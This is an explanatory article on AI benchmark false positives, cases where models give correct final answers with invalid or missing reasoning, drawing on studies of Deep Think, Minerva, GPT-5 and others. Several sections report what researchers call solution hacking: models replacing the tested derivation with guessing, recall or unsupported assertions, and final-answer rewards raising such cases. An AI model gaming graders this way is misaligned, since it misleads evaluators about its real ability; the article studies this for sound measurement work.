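# Correct answers without valid reasoning on easy and hard AI benchmarks

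## What a correct answer without valid reasoning is

Researchers test AI models in mathematics and science with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with reference answers. The model writes out a solution and states an answer at the end. A program extracts that answer, converts it to a standard form and compares it with the reference. If the two match, the model gets full credit, regardless of the reasoning in its solution. Final-answer accuracy is the share of questions that the model answers correctly by this test.

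Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) call this way of grading efficient, inexpensive and fully automated in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*. Two laboratories that apply the same rule to the same output will also get the same score. Marking whole arguments is slow. In *IMO 2024 and 2025*, vEnhance (2025), a marker at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), describes a team spending most of a day drafting the marking scheme for a single problem, followed by ten hours of reading scripts.

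A false positive is a correct final answer whose written solution contains no valid argument for it. Checking only the final answer does not detect these cases.

### Turbo the snail

Problem 5 of the 2024 olympiad is about Turbo, a snail on a board with 2024 rows and 2023 columns. Monsters hide in 2022 of the cells, with one in every row except the first and the last, and never two in the same column. Turbo starts each attempt anywhere in the first row and moves between cells that share a side. If he meets a monster, the attempt ends and he goes back to the top, remembering which cells were safe. The task is to find the smallest n for which some strategy gets him to the last row by the nth attempt, wherever the monsters are. The answer is 3.

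*Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, which Google commissioned from the independent research organisation Epoch AI, covers ten responses to this problem by Deep Think, a Google model that spends extra computation on each question. Four of the ten gave the answer 3, but the reasoning in all four was completely wrong. The model proposed going down two adjacent columns, one per attempt, and then tried to prove in the abstract that a third attempt must succeed, without ever specifying what that attempt would be.

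The plan works for some arrangements. Each column holds at most one monster, so once Turbo has met the monsters in two neighbouring columns, he knows the rest of both columns is clear. If one monster sits well above the other, he can go down the column with the lower monster until he is past the higher one, step across beneath it and continue to the bottom. But if the two monsters sit in diagonally adjacent cells, one blocks the way down and the other blocks the way across. When all the monsters lie on one long diagonal, every neighbouring pair blocks him in this way.

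Chen (2024), in *IMO 2024 Solution Notes*, gives a strategy that always works within three attempts. Two attempts cannot guarantee success, because Turbo may hit a monster on first stepping into the second row and another on first stepping into the third. On the first attempt, Turbo walks along the second row until he finds its monster. If that monster is not at the edge, he can pass it on the left or the right and then move underneath it, into a column he now knows is clear. The third row has only one monster, so at least one of these two paths is open. If the monster is at the edge, he takes a staircase path diagonally down and away from it. Either he reaches the bottom or he meets a second monster. The rest of that monster's row is then clear, so on the third attempt he can follow it back to the edge column, below the first monster, and go down.

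Chen adds that no strategy can guarantee, within two attempts, a set of monsters whose positions alone reveal a safe path. Deep Think's plan depends on finding exactly that, so no choice of columns rescues it. (The answer itself is not in dispute: Joseph Myers has written a complete solution in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.)

Deep Think would score 40% on this problem if only final answers were graded. Four other attempts gave the answer 2022, based on a plan to go down the 2021 middle columns and win on the next turn. Epoch AI notes that this can be a valid, though unproved, improvement on trying every column, so the attempts that get no credit arguably contain more sound mathematics than those that get full credit. Markers, by contrast, gave human contestants points for the ideas in their arguments. The IMO (2024) paper gives each problem 7 points, and according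 to vEnhance, most scripts scored 0, 1 or 7.

It is unclear how the model arrived at 3. Epoch AI points out that the problem was public before the model's knowledge cut-off, so the answer may have been in its training data.

### Shortcuts, and when they are legitimate

Deep Think at least attempted a proof. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, use the term solution hacking for cases in which a model replaces the step that a problem exists to test with search, guessing, recall or bare assertion. Their audit of solutions by leading models supplied a list of the usual routes:

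- Numerical search. A problem gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes whose product it is. One model took the sixth root, got about 200,162, tested the odd numbers nearby for primality and multiplied runs of primes until the product came out right.
- Partial enumeration, which stops without showing that the search was complete. A standard illustration from number theory is the question for which whole numbers n the value 2ⁿ − 7 is a perfect square. Trying every n up to 20 gives 3, 4, 5, 7 and 15. That list happens to be complete, but nothing in the search rules out a larger n.
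- Extrapolating a pattern. Faced with a sequence that began 1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9, a model noticed that the terms looked like rounded-down multiples of some constant near 1.6, and settled on the golden ratio because it fitted.
- Guessing a formula. Asked for the longest closed tour through 1,038 equally spaced points on a circle, a model stated 2m² − 2m + 2 as the known maximum for 2m points, checked it for 4, 6 and 8 points and substituted. It gave no argument that a longer tour is impossible.
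- Guessing an answer and checking it. Asked to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass, a model recalled thallium sulphate and confirmed the percentage. It never computed the figures for the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%).

A residual category covers everything else, such as dropping a condition without saying so and solving the easier problem that remains. The shortcut success rate, g, is the probability that the model answers correctly when it has no valid solution.

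None of these techniques is wrong in itself. Going through cases is a proof if the solution shows that the cases are exhaustive. Numerical computation is a sensible check on a result that the model has already derived, and anyone may cite an established theorem or eliminate the options in a multiple-choice question. Ren and colleagues compare the thallium solution with another in which a model also tried out compounds but, unlike in the thallium solution, used the data to justify its answer. The model first derived from the data an equation linking the mass of the metal to the mass of its partner. It then tried iron, checked every stated condition and used the same equation to exclude the other candidates.

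To decide whether a shortcut counts as valid reasoning, Ren and colleagues ask whether it replaces an essential step, whether it bypasses the ability under test or exercises it in an unexpected way, and whether the reasoning establishes the answer or only shows that a candidate fits some of the conditions. These criteria apply only to questions that test a derivation. They advise against applying their audit to questions that test knowledge, where recall is the right method.

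### Flaws that are not shortcuts

A model can also make an ordinary mistake and still reach the right answer. The broadest criterion for this is the process error, a false step anywhere in a written solution. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, apply it to physics solutions by recording the earliest step that commits to a false claim. The claim counts even if the model later corrects it or never uses it, but a missing derivation alone does not.

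A process error therefore removes an answer's support only if it affects a load-bearing step, meaning a step without which the written argument no longer supports the answer. Yeadon and colleagues describe two solutions in which a load-bearing step failed. One question asked whether putting a mute on the bridge of a violin raises or lowers a certain resonance frequency. The model argued "down" because the amplitude decreases, which is the wrong quantity, but the answer was correct because the mute's added mass lowers the frequency. The other question asked how many eigenvalues (characteristic values of an equation, here from a theory with extra dimensions of space) lie below 14. The model claimed that the non-zero ones come in identical pairs. The two in question are actually different, at about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was right.

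Studies that count false positives define them differently. Wang and colleagues include jumps in reasoning, logical errors, calculation errors and misunderstood concepts, but let their annotators excuse a minor slip that does not affect the answer. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) are stricter in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. They count a solution that finds x = −5 instead of the true value, 5, even when the final answer is only the absolute value of x. They also count a solution that divides by x without checking that x is not zero, even if x is in fact nonzero.

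Their title refers to abrupt jumps to a correct expression that no earlier step justifies. In one example, the task was to find all pairs of functions that satisfy an equation for every positive integer n. The model tried two simple pairs, which failed, and then gave the correct pair without deriving it. It checked the case n = 1 and dismissed all other pairs with an incorrect calculation.

Applied strictly, the three definitions sort correct answers quite differently:

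| Solution with a correct answer | Process error | False positive | Solution hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim in an approach the model abandons, then a valid argument | Yes | No | No |
| Violin mute | Yes | Yes | No, if it was an honest mistake |
| Tour formula stated from memory | No | Yes | Yes |
| Six primes found by search | No | No | Yes |

The last row, the prime search, is debatable. A whole number factors into primes in only one way, so multiplying the six primes and getting the right product proves the answer. Ren and colleagues present the search as a clear hack because it bypasses the number theory that the problem was built around. The solution should be accepted if the text only has to support its conclusion, but not if the model has to show the intended skill.

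The definitions also lead to different statistics. The false-positive share is the number of false positives divided by the number of correct answers. The hack ratio of Ren and colleagues is the share of all audited solutions, right or wrong, that their audit flags as solution hacking, although their formal definition covers only correct answers. Their derivation-adjusted accuracy is the share of problems that a model answers correctly without hacking. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 problems right, and an audit flags 10 of those solutions and 24 of the wrong ones. The hack ratio is then 34%, the flagged share of correct answers is 25%, and derivation-adjusted accuracy is 30%. A hack ratio from one study is therefore not comparable with a flagged share of correct answers from another.

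An AI judge is a language model that assesses another model's written solutions, usually because there are too many for people to read. Pass@k is the share of problems on which at least one of k attempts gives the correct answer. Deep Think passes the Turbo problem at k = 10, although none of its ten solutions is valid.

### What "hard" means

Claims that false positives become more common on harder problems depend on what makes a problem hard, and studies use three different yardsticks.

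Some papers judge difficulty by the source of the problem. Ren and colleagues treat textbook exercises as easy, competition problems as medium and questions from a frontier exam as hard. Others use ratings assigned by people. Chen, for instance, rates olympiad problems on a hardness scale, where the problem about Turbo the snail scores 35, or "tough". A third measure is the model's own success rate. Mang and colleagues assembled a test set from 32 problems that a small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 tries, but never with sound reasoning. Such a set is useful for checking whether stronger models make the same reasoning errors, but it cannot show how common those errors are.

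These yardsticks can give conflicting results. Epoch AI gave Deep Think a grade-school question, which is very easy judged by its source, but the model got it wrong. The task was to find how many trucks, each able to carry 2,000 pounds, are needed to move 80 flagstones of 75 pounds each in one trip. Dividing the total weight by the capacity gives exactly 3, but each truck can hold only 26 whole stones, so three trucks carry 78 and a fourth is needed.

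The benchmarks that matter most here are, roughly from easiest to hardest by source:

- GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems on which leading models score close to 100%.
- MATH, which consists of high-school competition problems with labels from level 1 to level 5.
- OlympiadBench, with olympiad-level problems in mathematics and science whose answers may be numbers, formulas, intervals or functions.
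- Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics with a subset suited to automatic grading.
- Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a 2025 benchmark of 2,500 expert-written questions across many subjects.
- FrontierMath, Epoch AI's own benchmark, which had 350 problems at the time of the Deep Think test, from advanced undergraduate level to research. Its designers tried to make the answers resist guessing.

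### The text and the computation

All of these criteria apply to what the model wrote, which may differ from the computation that produced the answer. When Mang and colleagues made a small model answer with no written reasoning, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely outputs for between 33% and 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. A model that can find an answer this way could then write a valid proof around it. A written solution may also omit sound reasoning that the model did use, since Deep Think works in a hidden chain of thought before it writes its solution. A false positive therefore means only that the written solution does not justify its answer.

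## The arithmetic that links difficulty to guessing

Suppose a model takes a test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. It finds a valid solution to 500 of them and picks an option at random on the rest, getting about 125 of those right. About 125 of its 625 correct answers, or 20%, are therefore false positives. On a harder test of the same format, the model validly solves only 100 questions and guesses on 900, getting about 225 of those right. Now about 225 of its 325 correct answers, or 69%, are false positives. Each guess still has a 25% chance of being correct, but the share of false positives rises because the model guesses more often and validly solves fewer questions.

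The general formula needs two quantities. Let s be the share of problems that the model validly solves, and let g be the shortcut success rate, its chance of a correct answer on the others. Valid solutions add s to final-answer accuracy and shortcuts add (1 − s)g, so:

Final-answer accuracy = s + (1 − s)g

False-positive share = (1 − s)g / [s + (1 − s)g]

With four options and blind guessing, g is 0.25. The other columns below are for answers that are harder to guess.

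| Share validly solved, s | g = 0.25 | g = 0.05 | g = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.7% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 31% | 8% |
| 0.02 | 92% | 71% | 33% |

The false-positive share rises down every column although g stays the same. For each valid solution there are g(1 − s)/s false positives, so false positives outnumber valid solutions when s is below g/(1 + g). This threshold is 20% for four-option questions and about 1% when g is 0.01.

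The number of options on a real exam can vary from question to question. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures* (2026), the average chance of guessing a multiple-choice answer correctly was 0.28. Two models, Mathstral and LLaMA, did not score significantly above that, so luck alone could explain their scores.

### What changes when problems get harder

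A fall in s is only one of the things that can happen on a harder test. The model may also turn to shortcuts more often when it is stuck, and the answers may be easier or harder to guess. Both of these change g. If t is the share of unsolved problems on which the model tries a shortcut, and h is the chance that the shortcut gives the right answer, then g is roughly t × h. (Lucky mistakes, like the one about the violin mute, add a little more.)

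A hypothetical example shows how these changes combine. Suppose that on an easy test s is 0.5, t is 0.2 and h is 0.1. Then g is 0.02, and 2% of correct answers are false positives. If s falls to 0.1 and nothing else changes, that share rises to 15%. If the model also tries shortcuts on 80% of the problems it cannot solve, g rises to 0.08 and the share to 42%. But if the harder test also has answers that are harder to guess, so that h is only 0.002, the share is 1.4%, which is lower than on the easy test.

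An answer format that is hard to guess can offset a drop in valid solutions. A model that validly solves 90% of a four-option test has a false-positive share of 2.7%. To keep the share there when the model validly solves only 10%, g would have to fall from 0.25 to about 0.003. This is possible in theory. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and every value is equally likely, a blind guess succeeds one time in a thousand, and a model that validly solves 10% of the test has a false-positive share of 0.9%.

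The answers to real problems are rarely spread so evenly. The answer to the problem about Turbo the snail could have been any whole number up to 2023, the number of columns, yet Deep Think repeatedly gave the correct answer, 3, without a valid argument.

#### Guessing more when stuck

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) have some evidence on whether models guess more as problems get harder. Their benchmark, *OMEGA*, generates problems from templates at graded levels of complexity. The test used problems that ask for the rank of a matrix, which is the number of its linearly independent rows. The standard method for finding the rank is almost mechanical, and each step is easy to check.

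Sun and colleagues collected the attempts in which DeepSeek-R1, a model with a readable chain of thought, gave a wrong answer. A second model, o4-mini, labelled each line of reasoning as a computation, a conjecture about the final answer, or something else. Computation took up about 65% of the text at the lowest level of complexity but less than 40% at level 7, where conjecture had largely replaced it. The computations at level 7 were more accurate than those at the lower levels, so arithmetic errors alone do not explain the failures. They suggest that the model tends to avoid systematic calculation.

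This is evidence that t rises with difficulty, at least for one model on one type of problem. But the sample contains only wrong answers, so it omits any conjectures that turned out to be right, which are the ones that could have produced false positives. We therefore cannot determine h or g from this study.

Another of their experiments shows that guessing can also fail when problems get harder. Several leading models came close to 100% on one type of problem at low complexity when they had up to 32 attempts each. At level 6 they got nothing right. With no correct answers, there are no false positives, and the false-positive share is undefined.

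#### Answers that are easier to hit by mistake

The numbers in a question can affect how easy it is to reach an answer without valid reasoning. Imran and Bulathwela (2026) show this in *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*. Their data were 20,964 answers, each with an explanation, that schoolchildren gave to 15 questions on Eedi, a mathematics teaching platform. Expert raters had found flawed reasoning in 343 correct answers, roughly 3% of all the correct answers.

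One question was (−8) − (−5). Some pupils reasoned that 8 minus 5 is 3 and that the result must be negative because the question contains negative numbers. This gives −3, which is right. The same rule would also give −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the right answer is 3.

That question accounted for 138 of the 343 cases. Another 107 came from a question on equivalent fractions, which asked for A when A/10 = 9/15. Together, they made up 71% of the total. The category is a little broader than false positives, because some pupils on the fractions question had cross-multiplied mechanically, which is a valid method even if they did not understand it. On the equation 2y = 24, where the usual misunderstandings do not lead to 12, the rate of correct answers with flawed reasoning was only 0.06%.

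The type of question did not explain the difference. Imran and Bulathwela compared questions that a memorised procedure can answer with questions that need some understanding. The first group had far more of these cases, but the gap disappeared without the two questions.

For a pupil who believes the faulty rule about negatives, g is 1 on (−8) − (−5) and 0 on (−5) − (−8), although both questions test the same skill. The g in the formula is an average over all the problems the model cannot solve, and there is no general reason for it to rise or fall with difficulty. Question writers can partly control it by checking whether common mistakes give the right answer and changing the numbers if they do.

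### How psychometrics deals with guessing

Psychometricians, who study the measurement of human abilities, have dealt with the same problem since multiple-choice tests came into wide use. Their early remedy was the correction for guessing, which Frary (1988) explains in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*. If someone gets R questions right and W wrong, and each question has C options, then:

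Corrected score = R − W/(C − 1)

With five options, a blind guesser gets one question right for every four wrong, so 12 wrong answers imply 3 lucky guesses. A person with 25 right, 12 wrong and 13 blank would score 22. When nobody leaves blanks, this correction is the same as solving the accuracy formula for s with g = 1/C. The model in the opening example scored 32.5% on the harder test, and the correction lowers that to 10%, the share it validly solved.

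The correction works there only because the model either had a valid solution or guessed blindly. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, calls the same assumption about human test-takers "usually totally implausible". People often know enough to rule out some of the options. In one of Frary's examples, a person can eliminate one of the four options on each of 15 questions and guesses among the other three. On average, that person gets 5 right and 10 wrong, which leaves 1⅔ points after the correction. Frary therefore considers "correction for guessing" a misnomer, because the corrected score is not what the person would have got without guessing.

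*The Nedelsky Model for Multiple Choice Items* (2003) accounts for this partial knowledge. In this model, people discard the options they recognise as wrong, then guess at random among the rest. Someone who can rule out two of four options has a g of 0.5, but a g of 0.25 on a harder question where they can rule out none. So g may fall as multiple-choice questions get harder, but not enough to offset a large fall in s.

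*Estimation of Person Ability under Rapid and Effortful Responding* reports that observed success rates from guessing are often much lower than chance, which is one over the number of options. This is probably because weak test-takers still use their judgement, which leads them to the wrong options.

#### The three-parameter model

Item response theory describes each question separately, with a curve that relates a test-taker's ability to the probability of a correct answer. The version that allows for guessing has three parameters:

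P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. The floor, c, is the probability that a test-taker of very low ability answers correctly.

This has the same form as the accuracy formula, with c in place of g and 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))) in place of s. If we read that fraction as the chance of a valid solution, we can calculate a false-positive share for each question. With a = 1 and c = 0.25, the share is 3% when ability exceeds difficulty by two units, 20% when they are equal, 65% when difficulty exceeds ability by two units, and 93% when it does so by four. This reading is an interpretation, because researchers fit these curves to right and wrong answers without looking at anyone's reasoning.

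The floor is also harder to interpret for language models than for people. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets it at one divided by the number of options, assuming that the worst models guess at random. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) estimates it from the data and treats it as covering any success that does not depend on knowledge. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) warns that the floor may reflect memorisation, learned heuristics or a model's preference for certain answers rather than literal guessing. Including a floor consistently improved estimates on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, but gave mixed results on the other benchmarks.

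#### Do people guess more on hard questions?

Andrich, Marais and Humphry (2012) tested this in *Using a Theorem by Andersen and the Dichotomous Rasch Model*. The Rasch model is a simpler relative of the three-parameter model, with no floor, in which the probability of a correct answer depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. If people guess on questions that are too hard for them, those questions get more correct answers than ability alone would produce, and the model underestimates their difficulty.

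The researchers first estimated each person's chance of success on each question. They then discarded every response, right or wrong, for which that chance was low, and estimated the questions' difficulties again from the rest. Without guessing, the estimates should have stayed about the same. They tried the method on simulated data, then applied it to answers from Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test in which people choose the piece that completes a pattern. The difficulty estimates for the hard questions were higher the second time, and the results indicated guessing on a substantial number of them.

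This supports the idea that guessing contributes more when a question is hard for the person answering it. But the method works on averages and cannot identify which correct answers were guesses, and neither can the pattern of wrong answers. *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors* (2026) points out that an even spread of wrong answers across the options is consistent with random guessing, but would also appear if each wrong option attracted people with a different kind of partial knowledge.

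### Repeated attempts

Even a very small g matters for pass@k, because one lucky attempt is enough. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one lucky answer is:

1 − (1 − g)^k

With g = 0.01, the chance of guessing correctly at least once is 1% in one attempt, and about 10% in ten, 27% in 32 and 63% in 100. On a four-option question, where g = 0.25, it is about 94% in ten attempts.

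Suppose a model always solves 10 of 100 problems validly and never solves the other 90 validly, but guesses the right answer to each of those 90 with probability g = 0.01 per attempt. With one attempt at each problem, it gets about 11 right, and 8% of its correct answers are false positives. With 32 attempts at each, it also guesses the right answer at least once on about 25 of the 90. Its pass@32 is then 35%, but it has no valid solution to 71% of the problems it gets credit for.

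Real attempts are not fully independent. A model that makes the same wrong guess every time gains nothing from another try. But the risk is large enough that researchers take precautions:

- *INFUSER* (2026) leaves pure multiple-choice benchmarks out of its pass@k curves.
- *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at 32 attempts, because a very large k gives flawed reasoning more chances to hit the right answer.
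- The developers of Minerva, a language model for mathematics, looked for false positives among problems with only one correct attempt, as they describe in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022).

*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes a different statistic, Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a proportion τ of the attempts are correct. If τ is 10%, a model with 32 attempts needs at least four correct answers for a problem to count. With g = 0.01, the chance of getting them by luck is about 0.03%, compared with 27% for at least one correct answer. This works against random guesses but not against a shortcut that gives the right answer every time, like the pupils' rule for (−8) − (−5).

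#### GPT-5 on FrontierMath

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) includes a real curve of this kind. Epoch AI ran OpenAI's GPT-5 model 32 times on 290 FrontierMath problems and counted how many it had answered correctly at least once. The last column below shows the results expected if luck produced all the gains. It assumes that the model validly solves the same 28% of problems on every run and has a constant 0.9% chance of a lucky answer on each of the others. With those values, the calculation matches the observed results at 1 and 32 attempts.

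| Attempts per problem | GPT-5, observed | Constant luck, calculated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 35% | 30% |
| 4 | 39% | 31% |
| 8 | 43% | 33% |
| 16 | 45% | 38% |
| 32 | 46% | 46% |

GPT-5 gained 5.4 percentage points from the first doubling of attempts but only 1.5 from the last, whereas with constant luck each doubling would have brought a larger gain than the one before. Epoch AI also picked ten unsolved problems at random and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. It solved none of them, though constant luck would have produced about nine correct answers in those 1,000 attempts.

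So luck might explain the curve if it was concentrated on a few problems, but not if it was spread evenly over all of them. If some answers were easy to guess and the rest nearly impossible, the model would guess the easy ones in the first few runs and the curve would then flatten, as it did.

Valid solutions that the model finds only occasionally would look the same. Epoch AI gives the example of a ten-step problem where the model gets each step right half the time. On average, one attempt in 1,024 would succeed, and the model would need about 709 attempts for an even chance of solving the problem at least once. The calculation is the same as for lucky guesses, with the chance of a valid solution in place of g.

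Epoch AI considers a FrontierMath problem within reach of current models if any run has solved it, because random guessing scores about 0% on the benchmark. Its runs, from GPT-5 and other models, solved 165 problems in total. When Epoch sorted the runs into six groups, 140 of those problems had been solved in two or more groups, which is more overlap than blind luck would produce. But different models may share a shortcut rather than a skill, and someone would have to read the solutions to tell which.

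### When a model takes a shortcut it does not need

If s is the share of problems with a valid written solution and g is the success rate on the rest, accuracy is s + (1 − s)g. This formula is exact because it adds the correct answers with a valid solution to those without one. It does assume that a valid solution always gets credit, which fails when the reference answer is wrong. The formula becomes a prediction when someone estimates g separately, for example from the number of answer options. The prediction also assumes that the model uses shortcuts only when it has no valid solution available.

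That may not be true of easy problems. Suppose a model could validly solve 900 of 1,000 problems and a blind guess succeeds 1% of the time. The formula predicts a false-positive share of 0.1%. But suppose that on 180 of those 900 problems the model recalls or guesses the answer instead of deriving it, and is right 90% of the time. It then has 720 valid solutions, 162 correct answers from shortcuts it did not need, and 1 lucky guess on the remaining 100 problems. The false-positive share is 18%. On the 280 problems without a valid written solution, g is 58%, compared with the 1% assumed in the prediction.

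Unnecessary shortcuts of this kind could be most common on familiar problems, where recall is most likely to succeed. If they are common enough, the false-positive share will fall as problems get harder, reversing the trend in the table.

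## What experts found when they read correct solutions

We cannot tell from arithmetic alone whether false positives become more common on hard problems. The direct way to find out is to have mathematically trained people read solutions with correct final answers, as several research groups did between 2022 and 2025. Flawed reasoning was generally more common on harder problems, but the groups counted different things as flaws, and some of the most striking results are based on very few solutions.

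### Five levels of one benchmark

*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Google's paper on Minerva, gives an early count of false positives, which are correct final answers with incomplete or incorrect reasoning. Minerva's developers read the 62-billion-parameter version's answers to 100 randomly chosen questions from the MATH benchmark, 20 from each difficulty level. The false-positive share was below 5% at level 1, 10% at level 2, below 5% at level 3, 15% at level 4 and 30% at level 5.

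The developers did not report how many correct answers they read at each level, but all five figures fit a sample of 20 per level, with 0, 2, 0, 3 and 6 false positives. The 30% at level 5 would then represent 6 solutions, and the true share could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%, so level 5 may be no worse than level 4. There is stronger evidence that false positives are more common in the top two levels (9 in 40) than in the bottom three (2 in 60), since a gap that large would rarely arise by chance.

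The estimated false-positive share across the whole benchmark was 8%, lower than the simple average of 11% across the five levels if the two levels below 5% count as zero. The model gave more correct answers on the easier levels, so those levels carry more weight in the overall figure.

In a single attempt, Minerva answered 27.6% of the MATH questions correctly. If 8% of those answers were false positives, it validly solved about 25% of the questions, and g, its chance of a correct answer on the rest, was about 3%. The same g would produce the 30% false-positive rate at level 5 if Minerva validly solved about 6.5% of the questions there. So the higher rate on hard questions does not necessarily mean that Minerva guessed more often, or more successfully, on them.

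### One correct answer in 256 attempts

Minerva's developers also looked for false positives where they expected to find the most. They ran the same model 256 times on each MATH problem. On about 2,000 problems, the correct answer appeared at least once but was not the model's most common answer. On 270 of these, it appeared exactly once, and the developers read 25 of those solutions.

One task was to find how many whole numbers from 25 to 250 are not perfect cubes. The range contains 226 numbers, four of which are cubes (27, 64, 125 and 216), so the answer is 222. Minerva cubed 25 and 250, took the logarithms of the results to be 4 and 7, and concluded that there are 7 − 4 + 1 = 4 cubes. In another problem, a man waters his cacti every 9 days and feeds them every 60 days. He did both last Tuesday, and the task was to find the day of the week when he will next do both. The answer is Sunday,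 180 days later. Minerva took the lowest common multiple of 9 and 60 to be 90, subtracted 7 without a valid reason, and still arrived at Sunday.

The developers sorted the 25 solutions as follows:

| Classification | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Correct | 11 |
| Correct reasoning, but with unexplained steps | 4 |
| Right approach with a minor mistake | 4 |
| Wrong method | 4 |
| False positive on a problem that depends on a diagram | 2 |

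They put the false-positive share at roughly 30%, but for the same 25 readings it is 16% if only wrong methods count, 40% if the last three rows count, and 56% if unexplained steps count too.

Expert readers can also miss false positives, since at least one of the four solutions with supposedly correct reasoning in fact has invalid reasoning. The task was to multiply sin(arcsin 0.4 + arcsin 0.5) by sin(arcsin 0.5 − arcsin 0.4). Minerva added and subtracted the numbers inside the arcsines, which is not a valid operation, and got 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The two factors are actually about 0.805 and 0.112, but their product is exactly 0.09 because of a trigonometric identity that does not appear in the solution.

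Minerva's pass@256 on MATH was 84.5%. After subtracting estimated false positives, its developers put the true figure above 68%, so up to a fifth of the credited problems had no valid solution. That fraction is probably too high, because the developers applied the 30% false-positive rate to every problem where the model's most common answer was wrong, although they had measured it only on problems where the correct answer appeared once.

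### From grade school to olympiad

In *PROCESSBENCH*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared four benchmarks rather than five levels of one. The solutions came from twelve open models in the Qwen and Llama families. The researchers selected equal numbers of solutions with correct and incorrect final answers, and spread the selection across models so that neither the weakest nor the strongest dominated.

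Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics then looked for the first wrong step in each solution. They counted wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misunderstood concepts, and missing conditions or justifications that affected the solution's validity. These are the results for solutions with a correct final answer:

| Benchmark | Solutions read | With a process error | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
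| GSM8K | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

Zheng and colleagues believed they were the first to show that models make more process errors on harder problems even when the answer is right. Minerva's results by difficulty level had already suggested this, but from a far smaller sample. In their study, the share for Omni-MATH has a sampling error of about 4 percentage points either way.

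The rise appeared for every model in the study, and no model had a notably higher rate than the others, so a change in the mix of models between benchmarks does not explain it. Solution length explains little of it. Solutions averaged about five steps on GSM8K and about eight on Omni-MATH, and longer solutions leave more room for error. But if each step on Omni-MATH were as reliable as a step on GSM8K, the added length would raise the share only from 3.5% to about 5.5%.

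Some of these solutions may not be false positives, because the annotators did not record whether the answer depended on the error. They also did not have to record the type of error, so the data cannot show how many of the 259 Omni-MATH solutions did not support their answer. The annotators' criterion covers some missing justifications, unlike the one Yeadon and colleagues applied to physics solutions.

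Even these annotators found the task hard. They hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem themselves, so Zheng and colleagues gave them the reference solutions. Three annotators read each solution at first, and up to two more joined if those three disagreed. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three annotators gave the same verdict.

This filter probably removed more faulty solutions than sound ones, because readers can agree that a solution contains an error but disagree about where it starts. Among the Omni-MATH solutions it kept, the first three readers all agreed on 80% of those without an error but only 48% of those with one, a figure that includes solutions with wrong final answers. The true share of process errors may therefore be higher than the table shows.

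### Choosing the best of many attempts

Wang and colleagues counted false positives more directly. Their annotators excused minor slips, as well as any mistakes that the model corrected. They tested three general-purpose Llama models and three Qwen models specialised in mathematics. The test set had 100 problems from MATH, 100 from Omni-MATH, and 90 from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

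In the main comparisons, the model wrote 256 solutions to each problem. A second model trained to score solutions, called a reward model, picked the best one, and people read it if the answer was correct. The largest Qwen model's false-positive share rose with difficulty, from MATH to AIME to Omni-MATH.

False positives were also longer than the average solution with a correct answer, by 63% on MATH, 20% on AIME and 45% on Omni-MATH. But false positives were shorter and more common on Omni-MATH than on AIME, so Wang and colleagues concluded that length alone does not explain the trend.

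On AIME, the general-purpose models had a much higher false-positive share than the mathematical ones, whether their accuracy was higher or lower. The smallest Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, had a lower share than a Llama model with 70 billion, which skipped more steps and made more logical errors.

Wang and colleagues give an example in which the 70-billion-parameter model skipped the derivation. An AIME problem asked for a number based on the overlaps between pairs of equally large sets. The model wrote seven headed steps describing what it would do, such as deriving a formula and simplifying it, but carried out none of them. It then gave the correct answer, 245. A blind guess would be right one time in a thousand, so the model may have memorized the answer or found it without showing how.

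Another problem was to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| if ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1. A Qwen model assumed that the expression equals 1 at both ends of the range and −1 in the middle. This gave 8x² − 8x + 1 and the correct answer, 17. The model checked that this expression satisfies the condition, but gave no argument that 17 is the largest possible total.

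A third case shows how hard the criterion is to apply consistently. The model needed the whole-number part of a sum and calculated the sum as 3.32 instead of about 3.85, but the whole-number part is 3 either way. Wang and colleagues present this as a false positive, although annotators could have excused it under the paper's own rule.

#### Training on final answers

Wang and colleagues also compared two small Qwen models on AIME, one of which had been trained with rewards only for correct final answers. That model scored higher with the best of 256 attempts (30.0% against 27.8%), but it also had a higher false-positive share (25.9% against 16.0%).

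In whole numbers, the first model had 27 correct answers, including 7 false positives, and the second had 25, including 4. The first model therefore had 20 valid solutions and the second had 21, so the first model's lead disappears when only valid solutions count. But the models differ by only three false positives, which is far too few to show that this kind of training causes them.

#### What more attempts did

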